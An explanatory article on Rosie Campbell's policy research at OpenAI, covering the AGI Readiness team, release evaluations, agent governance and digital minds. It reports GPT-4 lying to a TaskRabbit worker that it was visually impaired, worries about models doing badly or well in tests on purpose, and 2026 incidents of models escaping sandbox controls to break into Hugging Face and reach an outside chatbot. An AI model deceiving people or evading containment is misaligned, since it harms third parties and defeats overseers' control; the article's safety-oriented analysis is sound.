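# Rosie Campbell's policy research at OpenAI and the AGI Readiness team

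## What was Rosie Campbell's job at OpenAI, and what was the AGI Readiness team for?

Rosie Campbell is a British AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from mid-2021 until late 2024. Her last post there was on the AGI Readiness team, led by the researcher Miles Brundage. The team examined whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that does most paid work better than people do. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024, and Campbell left soon afterwards. The team's purpose came before a jury in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

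### From the BBC to OpenAI

Campbell studied physics, with a fair amount of philosophy, then took a master's in computer science. Her first job was at BBC Research and Development, as a research engineer on new broadcasting technology. She traced her change of direction to reading *Doing Good Better* while at the BBC. She described this in Knowledge Distillation's *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, a podcast interview with Helen Byrne of the British chip company Graphcore. The book is about effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Some effective altruists were worried about advanced AI, hardly anyone was working on the problem, and it was close to her existing work.

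Campbell gave up research engineering in 2017, by her own account in Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*. In 2018 she moved to the United States to become assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a technical group that looks for ways to build provably beneficial AI. Part of her job was to help the research team grow. After a couple of years she went to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for research and coordination on responsible AI. She was its Head of Safety-Critical AI and worked mainly on how researchers should responsibly publish increasingly powerful results, according to the Foresight Institute's biography for her 2022 fellowship.

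Campbell began on the applied side of OpenAI, working on the safety of its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers back. Her work therefore had to deal with thousands of uses that OpenAI did not design. She wrote policies for users and helped build the monitoring and the procedures for responding to incidents. OpenAI had about 200 people when she arrived, and she remembered doing so many different things that she "constantly felt underwater". By 2022 she was a technical program manager in charge of a team of safety specialists.

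Campbell told Byrne that she had moved to the Policy Research team "just over a year ago" in an episode released on 7 March 2024, the date given in Audible's *Knowledge Distillation with Helen Byrne*. That puts the move around the start of 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published that March, still lists her under "Trust & safety policy", but such credits cover work done over the months before a release and don't necessarily show which team someone was on when it came out. Some press reports of her testimony say she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021. This is wrong because she spent her first year or more on the API, and the team did not yet exist under that name.

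Since leaving OpenAI, she has become managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status, according to Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*.

### Who did safety work in early 2024

By the time of the podcast OpenAI had more than 1,000 staff, and no single team was responsible for safety. Campbell described four:

- Superalignment worked on the basic technical question of how to keep AI systems reliably under human control and doing what people expect of them.
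- Safety Systems looked after the models that the public was already using. It built many of the tests, and many of the classifiers, which are programs that flag suspect use.
- Preparedness, then quite new, dealt with more extreme threats such as help with biological weapons or hacking. It set thresholds of harm and measured models against them, and OpenAI was not supposed to release a model that crossed one until it had found a way to reduce the risk.
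- Policy Research, her own team, took the widest view: what AI would do to society, how to make that go well, and what part OpenAI should play.

This was an employee's sketch in an interview, and it was incomplete. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would handle catastrophic risks, also mentioned a Security team and a Trustworthy AI team. The arrangement didn't last, either. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, and it has since broken up Preparedness and moved the work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

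Byrne asked how large OpenAI's safety teams were compared with the teams that make models more capable. Campbell gave no figures because she found it hard to separate the two kinds of work. Her example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. The technique teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a better product by training it to do more of what users ask. The same difficulty affects any attempt to measure OpenAI's commitment to safety by headcount.

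### What Policy Research did

The Policy Research team had a broad, even vague, remit. *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, an OpenAI job advertisement, describes the team as responsible for understanding the company's current and potential impact on the world and for recommending the best policies "at OpenAI and elsewhere". These policies could be laws, safety requirements or industry norms. The team included computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, economists and political scientists. The person hired for the geopolitics post might have studied how rival states would react to OpenAI's work, or what could be learned about monitoring AGI from the regimes that limit the spread of weapons.

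Some of the work was technical. In another advertisement for the same team, OpenAI sought a machine learning researcher to invent and prototype tests for dangerous capabilities, unfairness and untruthful answers, and to work with product teams on tools for responsible deployment. Husan Chahal, a researcher on the geopolitics team, described Policy Research's work as directed at both OpenAI and the other important actors in the field.

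Campbell's and Brundage's accounts mention three sub-teams besides geopolitics. One was Economic Research, led by Pamela Mishkin. Another, Collective Alignment, worked on the question of whose values a company should train its models to follow. Campbell offered no answer, but she thought the United Nations' declaration on human rights would work as a baseline and would not go far enough. A democratic process was another possibility, though democracy has its critics and choosing any process already involves assumptions. OpenAI could also make different models for different cultures, but the same question would return when those cultures came into conflict.

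The third sub-team, Policy Frontiers, was Campbell's own. It looked for policy issues that were perhaps a few years away but could arrive quickly, and that few people were working on. In the podcast she said she was on this sub-team; in her Roots of Progress profile she wrote that she led it, and listed among its subjects the governance of AI agents, the effect of AI on how people come to know things, and the ethics of digital minds. This is unusual work for a company to pay for, since it doesn't lead to a product and may have no use if the forecast is wrong. Campbell told Knowledge Distillation that the team did not yet have much that was concrete or useful to say about digital minds. She argued for working on the question anyway because, with so few others thinking about it, a small effort might have a large effect.

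Campbell described two ways the group's work reached the rest of the company. The group could try an idea out as a pilot, and if the pilot went well, another team usually took it over and made it a regular operation. Or the group could develop a policy proposal and discuss it with the Global Affairs department, whose staff would then advocate it to policymakers. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, the public reports on a model's risks. Both look like successful pilots. Either way, the group had to persuade another part of the company to take up the work, and afterward it had less to point to as its own.

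### From Policy Research to AGI Readiness

Brundage came to OpenAI from a postdoctoral post at Oxford and stayed for more than six years. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, the October 2024 essay in which he announced his departure, lists his roles there as research scientist on the Policy team, Head of Policy Research, and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He led Policy Research "and then AGI Readiness", so the group seems to have changed its name when he changed his title, though he does not say when. Campbell was still speaking of Policy Research in the March 2024 podcast, and Beebom's October news report on Brundage's resignation, *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, says he had taken the new title "recently". The AGI Readiness team therefore probably existed under that name for about eight months at most.

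In the new post, Brundage began to distinguish OpenAI's readiness from the world's. The first was whether the company could be trusted to look after increasingly powerful AI, and the second was whether everybody else could manage such systems, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. The second gave a team inside OpenAI the unusual job of thinking about how outsiders should constrain OpenAI, and Brundage came to believe that he could do that part better from outside the company.

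Brundage used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By that standard, he thought that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready. Whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question, which he thought depended on how safety culture developed inside the companies, how regulation changed their incentives and how difficult safety turned out to be. This is where the work differed most from that of Preparedness, which measured models. Readiness in his sense was mainly a property of institutions, so testing a model could not establish it.

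Campbell's description in court was narrower than Brundage's, which covers spreading the benefits as well as limiting the risks. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that the team's job was to think about "the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence) and how to mitigate them", and that it was particularly concerned about concentrations of power, with a small number of companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. The two accounts are compatible, but hers comes through a reporter, and she gave it a year and a half after the team closed, as a witness called by one side in a lawsuit.

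### AGI and the "levels of AI"

OpenAI (2024) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On the podcast, Campbell used a version of this definition with a threshold of over half of such work, and said she would not be surprised if existing techniques could reach it. She treated artificial sentience as a separate matter and was much less certain that current systems could achieve it.

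Brundage disliked the term. He called it overloaded, and complained that it suggests a more binary way of thinking than makes sense, as though a system either is AGI or is not. For OpenAI the binary reading had money attached. As the company's rules stood in 2024, its board would decide when it had attained AGI, and from that point the technology would fall outside Microsoft's licences. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, drew attention to this clause when the company showed its staff a quite different way of thinking about progress, a ladder of five levels:

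1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

In July 2024 OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company was at the first level and close to the second. Goldman objected that AGI appears nowhere on the scale, so readers cannot tell whether it arrives at level four, level five or beyond. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) added that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to pin down as AGI was, in which case the company had only replaced one vague term with another. Axios also noted that the levels left out systems that act on their own initiative and the possibility of sentience. Those omissions are close to two subjects that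 Policy Frontiers had taken up.

Brundage's team had been "fleshing out" a levels framework, apparently this one, when he left, and he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI soon. No such paper seems to have appeared. That is a pity, because a framework with several levels, unlike a single threshold, lets people consider what safeguards, laws and institutions should be in place before each one. It is unknown whether the draft did this or only sharpened the definitions.

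As far as the record shows, the team's role was advisory. Brundage described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board, whom he called "the audience of my advice". NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* also reports that the team "advised the company" on its own capacity and the world's. When the team was still called Policy Research, the Preparedness Framework listed it among several teams that Preparedness would consult when collecting recommendations for reducing a risk. There is no sign that Brundage or Campbell could hold back a model, or that anyone at OpenAI had to act on their recommendations.

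## How did Campbell and her colleagues think a model should be judged safe to release?

Campbell and her colleagues could not block a model's release, but they had fairly specific ideas about what OpenAI should check before releasing one. Campbell described the process step by step in her 2024 interview with Knowledge Distillation. She said no single test can settle whether a model is safe. OpenAI relied on five steps, each of which could catch some problems the others missed.

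### From training data to monitoring

OpenAI first filters the training data to try to remove low-quality text and material it does not want the model to learn. This is the only step that keeps knowledge out of the model in the first place. But a filter removes only what somebody has thought to look for, and a capable model may be able to piece together a dangerous procedure from ordinary textbooks.

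Training on this data produces a base model, which Campbell described as not very helpful and sometimes toxic. OpenAI then trains the model further, mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It tells the human raters what counts as a good or bad answer, and it tries to make the model refuse requests such as writing a racist screed or helping with a terrorist plot. This training changes how the model tends to answer but leaves in place much of the information it learned earlier, so a user who finds a wording that the training did not cover may still get the answer.

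Evaluations, or "evals", come next. Some check that the model has not become worse at trivia or maths. Others measure its behaviour, such as how often it refuses a problematic prompt. Campbell worked on a third type, dangerous capability evaluations, which measure how good a model is at hacking or how much it knows about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These are needed because a model can refuse every question about pathogens and still know a great deal about them. Evaluations can miss dangers that their designers did not think of. Campbell also mentioned a worry that more advanced models might behave well in tests in order to get deployed. She hoped that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, would one day expose this.

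The fourth step is red teaming, for which OpenAI hires outside experts in fields such as disinformation, because its own staff don't know enough about each field to push the model to its limits. Experts can improvise, so they find problems that prepared tests don't cover. Their findings depend on whom OpenAI invites and how much time they have, so a red team finding no problems is only weak evidence that the model has none.

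Brundage credits his teams with starting this programme and with the first several system cards. The contributor list in OpenAI's GPT-4 report partly supports the claim about system cards. It names Brundage and about 40 other people, including Pamela Mishkin, under "System card & broader impacts analysis", but does not show who led the work. Campbell is not named in that group, so the list does not identify her as an author of the card.

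The last step is to monitor how people use the model. Classifiers flag signs of disinformation, harmful instructions or abuse, and OpenAI can then act against the user. Campbell called this "post hoc", meaning that it mostly helps the company understand misuse and does little to change the model's outputs. Monitoring is the only one of the five steps that deals with how the public actually uses the model, but the user may already have the model's answer by the time a classifier flags it.

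The list has aged quite well. In August 2026 the AI governance institute GovAI published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, which describes five current practices. Four are on Campbell's list: data filtering, further training, evaluations and monitoring. The fifth is access control, or deciding who may use a capability. GovAI classes evaluations as a governance measure because they inform the decision to release a model but don't make it safer by themselves; someone still has to decide which result is bad enough to act on.

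### Two tiers of tests

Campbell thought the science of evaluation was at an early stage, and she described a range of methods. Question-and-answer or multiple-choice tests are at one end. A computer can run and mark them in bulk, which makes them cheap, but it is hard to make them measure what matters. Campbell said she would hardly know how to write a quiz to test whether a model could copy itself onto the internet, though she might ask what it knew about Bitcoin. At the other end, testers give the model the real task, with real tools and sometimes real people, and see how far it gets. This is far more informative, but it is slow and expensive and carries its own risks.

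Her group had discussed having OpenAI run the cheap tests often and follow up with the costly test when a model scored above a set threshold. The cheap tests would then only need to be good at picking out models that deserve a closer look, not to prove that a model is dangerous.

The outcome then depends on where the threshold is. In an invented example, a company produces 200 versions of its models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and the costly test always gives the right answer.

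| Score that triggers the costly test | Dangerous versions caught | Dangerous versions missed | Costly tests run | Costly tests spent on safe versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 9 | 1 | 47 | 38 |
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 105 | 95 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches three more dangerous versions and takes 31 additional costly tests, or about ten for each version caught. Lowering it to 30 catches only one more, for another 58 tests. If a costly test costs *c* and a missed danger does harm *H*, the first change is worth making when *H* is more than about 10*c*, and the second only when *H* is more than 58*c*. A threshold of 70 could therefore be good enough for a model that might insult its users, while a model that might help somebody start a pandemic justifies the extra tests needed at 30.

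In practice, nobody knows the numbers in the table. A company that runs the costly test only on high scorers never learns how many dangerous models scored low, so it would need to run the test on a few low scorers too. A model that deliberately did badly on the quiz would also defeat the arrangement, because it would never reach the second tier.

OpenAI later adopted a very similar approach. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* combines automated "scalable evaluations", which have thresholds fixed in advance, with "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, to check the automated results. It is unclear whether the idea came from Campbell's group. Others could easily have arrived at it, because doctors have long screened patients in the same way.

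### The captcha test

Campbell's example of a costly evaluation was one that ARC Evals, an outside group now called METR, carried out on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. As she told it, the testers wanted to see whether the model could copy its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto the internet. During the test, the model ran into a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get past it. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and the model answered that it had a visual impairment.

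The conversation did go much like that. OpenAI printed the messages in GPT-4's system card, along with the reasoning that the testers had prompted the model to write out. The model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so its false answer was not an accident.

The testers helped much more than Campbell's version suggests. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay that draws on the testers' own six-page file about the episode, they gave GPT-4 the details of a debit card with $250 on it. Its only initial task was to get a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a captcha-solving service, and send back the login, so the plan to use a person came from the testers. GPT-4 also couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands to open pages, click and type, according to METR's *Update on ARC's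 recent eval efforts* (2023). GPT-4's main contribution was the conversation, including the lie.

Campbell also describes the aim slightly inaccurately. According to the system card, the testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. They asked whether this program, with a cloud server, a little money and an account for a language model API, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The copies could call a model through the API, so GPT-4 would not have had to steal its own weights.

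The group concluded that the versions it tested could not do this effectively, though the captcha story alone could easily give the opposite impression. OpenAI acknowledged two important limits on this result in the card. The testers could not train the model further for the task, and they did not have the final version that OpenAI released.

The second limit turned out to matter in a more systematic follow-up study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied autonomous replication and adaptation, which they described as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles. They gave simple agents 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. The agent that used GPT-4 as released completed three more tasks than the one that used an earlier version. This is a problem for testing before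 release, because a company that tests an early version and releases a later one has tested a weaker model. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

### Harms that OpenAI could and could not undo

Byrne suggested that evaluations would keep improving as things went wrong. Campbell agreed for risks that are neither catastrophic nor irrevocable. In those cases, she thought it was fine to release a model in a limited way, see how people used it and fix problems as they came up. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

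She made an exception for harms that would be catastrophic or very hard to undo, which she thought had to be stopped before release. One example was a model that could copy itself and spread, which she compared to a computer virus that nobody can get rid of. The other was a model that helped somebody create a new and deadly pathogen, "COVID plus plus".

The distinction is sensible, but it makes some of the five steps matter more than others. Monitoring is of little use against irreversible harm, so a company has to rely almost entirely on evaluations and red teaming, and Campbell thought the science of evaluation had a long way to go. The rule also requires a company to know before release what kind of harm a model could cause, but one purpose of a limited release is to discover harms that nobody predicted. "Reversible" also describes the company's situation better than the user's, since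 OpenAI can patch a model that gives bad medical advice, but someone may already have followed that advice.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review models before deployment, but Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. Campbell raised the case when she testified in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people knew it followed reliably, though she did not think the model itself was a great risk.

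The Indian deployment might well have been acceptable under Campbell's own rule about harms, because it was limited to one country and Microsoft could have switched it off. The problem is that Microsoft went ahead before the body responsible for making that judgement had done so. If a company can skip the review whenever it thinks the risk is small, the review will cover only models that somebody already considers dangerous and miss those that everybody has underestimated. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, made much the same point in court when he said that what mattered was "the process issue".

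An organisation that insists on full review for every low-risk trial will be slow, and its staff may come to treat the review as a formality. A company can deal with that by writing a lighter procedure for small trials rather than exempting them. The case also showed that better tests would not have been enough, because OpenAI's review could do little if a partner that already had the model could deploy it first. TechCrunch counts the episode among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, its chief executive, for a few days in 2023.

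Press accounts of that period also mention a separate dispute over whether OpenAI's lawyers had said that GPT-4 Turbo, a later version announced in November 2023, could skip the safety board. Campbell's reported testimony is about the case involving Bing in India.

### OpenAI's reviews in 2026

OpenAI's process now starts well before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, issued on 18 November 2026, divides work on a model into the stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, the model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

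During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sealed environment with no internet connection, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Before employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily staff can monitor it. Only the third stage, release, resembles the process that Campbell described. OpenAI runs more evaluations, publishes a system card, has outsiders test the most capable models and looks for misuse after release.

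An incident in July 2026 prompted the earlier start. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. Campbell's rule, to stop the irreversible harms before release, would not have helped, because the model was still in the laboratory. The harm also arose from a dangerous capability evaluation, which was meant to give warning of such dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the general point in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development itself.

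Stopping a model quickly also matters more. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company's new monitoring adds computing overhead, which Constantin (2026) puts at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

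Safety cases depart further from Campbell's scheme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and the aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. With two tiers of tests, a model goes ahead unless a score is worrying, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show why going ahead is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases remain a goal for now. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

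Outside testers also have closer access than they did in 2023. METR, which then had only an early version of GPT-4 to test, is one of four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a November 2026 programme that lets them examine models and safeguards from inside the company. Some models now also fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers these models. It applies to external deployments and, for the risk that a model escapes oversight, to some internal ones.

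OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI began rewriting in August 2026, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the leaders can accept or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the process.

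## What did they propose for AI agents, and why did they study digital minds?

A person normally reads a chatbot's answer and can notice if something is wrong with it. Campbell worried about what would happen once models acted on their own output. Her simplest example, in the Knowledge Distillation interview, was a user asking a model for a plane ticket. The model sends a request to a booking system and then reports that the ticket is in the user's inbox, without anyone having looked at the booking in between.

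*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, was an attempt to work out who should do what to keep AI agents safe. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage were the lead authors, and Campbell was one of 13 contributing authors. There is no record of which passages she wrote, so the paper is better evidence of the group's thinking than of her own.

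### What counts as an agent, and who answers for it

Shavit and colleagues described AI systems by their degree of "agenticness" rather than sorting them into agents and non-agents. A system is more agentic when it can reach harder goals in more complicated surroundings, cope better with the unexpected and manage with less supervision. These are the four components of the definition, illustrated here with two invented booking systems.

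| Component | Less agentic | More agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | Buys a ticket for a flight the user has chosen | Plans a week's trip within a budget |
| Environmental complexity | Uses one airline's booking system | Works across airlines, hotels and calendars |
| Adaptability | Gives up when the flight sells out | Finds another route |
| Independent execution | Asks before every step | Works for hours without supervision |

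This approach avoids a fruitless argument about whether GPT-4 was really an agent, and it suits products that gain one new tool at a time. It is less convenient for lawmakers, who have to say which systems a rule covers. Shavit and colleagues didn't offer a scale for any of the components, or a way to rank a system that does one narrow job unsupervised against one that does many jobs under close supervision.

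They divided responsibility among three main parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around it, including any connection to tools such as a payment system. The user gives the system a goal. One company can have more than one role. For example, if a firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's API, OpenAI is the developer and shares the deployer's role with that firm. The compute provider, whose chips run the system, and outsiders such as an airline are also involved.

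The division matters because each party can blame the others. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld their credit card, and the airline could have required a human's consent. The proposed remedy was to agree in advance on what a prudent developer, deployer and user should each do, so that people can see who fell short after an accident. Under the proposal, at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, never the AI system alone.

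Courts can already handle the easy cases. Shavit (2024), in *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum, described a passenger who relied on wrong information about a discount from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline tried to hold the chatbot responsible, and lost. But that case had one obvious deployer and a chatbot that only gave information. It is much harder to say who should pay when three companies are involved and the system spends money.

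### One flight, seven practices

Suppose a user tells an agent to book a Friday flight from London to Lisbon for under £200. Somebody should first have tested whether the agent is suitable for the task. Small error rates add up over many actions. If a booking takes 20 steps and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole booking correctly only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). Shavit and colleagues suggested that deployers test subtasks separately, starting with risky ones such as payment, and then test the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. They left open how much testing is "sufficient" and which failures no test could be expected to find.

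The deployer should also limit what the agent can do and require the user's approval for important actions. The agent would show the flight, the date and the full price before paying. But a user who has to approve twenty small decisions will soon stop reading them, and an agent that cannot pay might get around the limit by emailing a travel agent and asking them to buy the ticket. It is still unclear which actions should always need approval, and how to stop users from approving them without reading. The paper mentions minimum review times as one possibility.

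Default behaviours cover what the user didn't think to say. An agent should assume that people would rather not spend money, choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal, and ask when it is unsure, such as whether "Friday" means this week or next. If it asks too often, it becomes a nuisance and may collect sensitive information. Shavit and colleagues asked how to balance defaults that conflict. The cheapest ticket to Lisbon is probably non-refundable, so an agent buying one has to choose between saving money and avoiding an irreversible action.

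Legibility means letting the user see the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions, so that the user might notice, for example, that the agent has picked the wrong Friday. Language models make this easy because they can write out their reasoning step by step, which Campbell called "super important" for checking that a system will do what its user wants. The authors already knew that a model does not always rely on the reasoning it writes down, and that the text can run to thousands of words. They asked how developers could make the written reasoning match the model's actual reasoning more closely. Visible reasoning has since become a less dependable check, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

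Few users will read the log of a flight booking, but a second AI system can read it for them and raise an alarm if the agent is about to buy a £900 ticket. Shavit found this practice, automatic monitoring, the most promising. It adds to the running cost, and could double it if the monitor is the same model as the agent. A malicious instruction hidden on a travel website might also fool both the agent and the monitor. It is still unclear how a deployer can verify that a monitor catches mistakes when it was trained in much the same way as the agent, or is less capable. Shavit liked an audience member's suggestion to let users choose a rival company's model as the monitor. This would help if the two models made different mistakes, but a second company would then see the user's travel plans.

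Attributability protects the airline, which could demand an identifier linking the agent to a person before accepting a booking. This would deter people from sending out agents with stolen cards. Shavit and colleagues wanted to keep such identification optional in many circumstances, because a universal system would make surveillance easy. They did not know how to verify identities in practice, and asked whether society could adapt the certificate authorities that already verify the identities of websites.

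Finally, the user should be able to interrupt the agent at any time, along with any further agents it has started. If the agent is interrupted after buying the outward flight but before buying the return, it should have a fallback ready, such as a message telling the user what is unfinished. The paper leaves open how to design fallbacks for everything an agent might do, and when, if ever, an agent should be able to prevent its own termination. Shavit admitted in his talk that some actions can't be undone, so people have to decide beforehand which ones to forbid. Stopping the agent won't refund the Lisbon ticket, so the user depends on the approval step to prevent an unwanted purchase.

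Most of these practices are common sense. Shavit said this was deliberate, because a practice can only serve as a standard if nobody is surprised to be held to it. The open questions were harder, and Campbell led a programme to pay other people to answer them. Shavit and colleagues announced grants of $10,000 to $100,000 with the paper, and the programme has since closed.

The paper leaves large gaps. It gives no method for protecting agents against hijackers, and its authors said that their practices were insufficient even for the risks of existing systems. They also did not recommend how to divide liability. OpenAI had an interest in that question, since a scheme that gives users duties also lets the company share the blame with them.

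### Adoption races and the airline analogy

Even if every party follows the practices, widespread use of agents could cause harms that no single party controls. Shavit and colleagues discussed several. Agents might displace workers, and some people and firms would be better placed than others to benefit. They might help cyberattackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Systems trained on similar data might also all fail at once. A lender whose chatbot normally fails 1% of the time may have enough staff to handle those cases, but not enough to cope if every chatbot fails on the same day.

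In the podcast, Campbell discussed the danger of companies racing to adopt agents that work well on average but can still fail in rare, important cases. If one software company uses agents to write code without supervision, its competitors may feel obliged to do the same, and they all end up with security flaws that each would have preferred to avoid. Campbell was particularly concerned about financial systems and energy management, where an agent might work "probably just fine" most of the time and then go badly wrong.

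She compared the problem to air travel. An airline can save money by cutting corners on safety, but a crash hurts every airline because it frightens people away from flying. Suppose there are ten airlines, and skimping on maintenance saves an airline $10 million but adds $4 million to its own expected losses from accidents and $2 million to each of the other nine's. An airline that skimps is $6 million better off whatever the others do, but if all ten skimp, each saves $10 million and loses $22 million. They would all gain from a standard that binds everyone, and Campbell thought AI companies should develop standards in the same way.

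The comparison works best for a spectacular failure that makes the public distrust AI agents in general. It works less well for ordinary failures. A crash is public and investigators look for its cause, but only the customer may notice a wrongly booked ticket, and that customer may blame just one brand. Shavit thought reputation could improve agents in this way, perhaps through "a Yelp for agents", but then the careless firm bears more of its own losses and the industry has less reason to act together.

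Airline passengers can stop flying, but the victims of an automated cyberattack may never have chosen to use the AI product, so they can't stop using it. It's also unclear whether AI users would leave. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and in November OpenAI still reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. This is only weak evidence that users would stay, since most of them may not have heard of the incident or thought it affected them.

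Airlines are safe partly because they fear losing customers, but also because they have to obey safety regulations. Shared technical standards for advanced AI were still at an early stage in October 2026. That month, the AI Security Institute proposed working with companies on best practice that might later inform formal standards, but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

### Agents with a wallet

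OpenAI now sells something close to Campbell's booking agent. Its Dots, launched in September 2026, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts that the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). They compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI started with subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan because, Sam Altman said, Dots needed a lot of computing power and a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. About two months later, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month.

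OpenAI still requires approval for purchases by agents. In April 2024 Shavit believed that no OpenAI system could start a transaction without a review. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that hides the user's card details from them and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment, for instance with a fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, so the white paper's question about which purchases should always need approval will soon have commercial consequences.

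Attributability has advanced less. OpenAI wants businesses' payment and risk systems to recognise legitimate purchases by agents, but some retailers ban agents. Payments are also the easy case, because a card already links a purchase to a person, whereas fraudulent emails sent by an agent may not be traceable to anyone.

Other features of Dots fit the white paper less well. OpenAI says in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they can "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that a television the user bought has dropped in price, and start a refund request once the user approves. Shavit and colleagues had defined the user as the party who starts an agent and gives it its goal, but here the agent suggests the goal. OpenAI also routes tasks to different models to save computing power, as Forlini notes, so a user who has tested a Dot on one job can't assume the same model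 will do the next.

### Digital minds

The white paper treated agenticness as separate from consciousness and from moral patienthood, which means having interests that matter morally for their own sake. For example, a system could be very good at booking flights without having any conscious experiences. Campbell's sub-team, Policy Frontiers, studied the questions about consciousness and moral patienthood that the paper left out.

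Campbell worried most that people would ask these questions about digital minds too late. She pointed out that factory farms exist even though many people think animals are sentient, or at least that their welfare matters. Companies might likewise run enormous numbers of copies of an AI system and discover that it had some morally important quality only after their business depended on it. The argument holds even if no existing system is sentient, because it relies only on a real possibility of sentience and on software being easy to copy.

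The analogy is weaker as evidence that AI systems have interests. Animals share much of our biology and did not learn to show pain by imitating us. A language model has learned from human writing how people describe pain, so its claim to suffer is very weak evidence that it does. Multiplying by a large number can also make almost any small probability look decisive, which is a reason to look for better evidence before spending heavily on protections.

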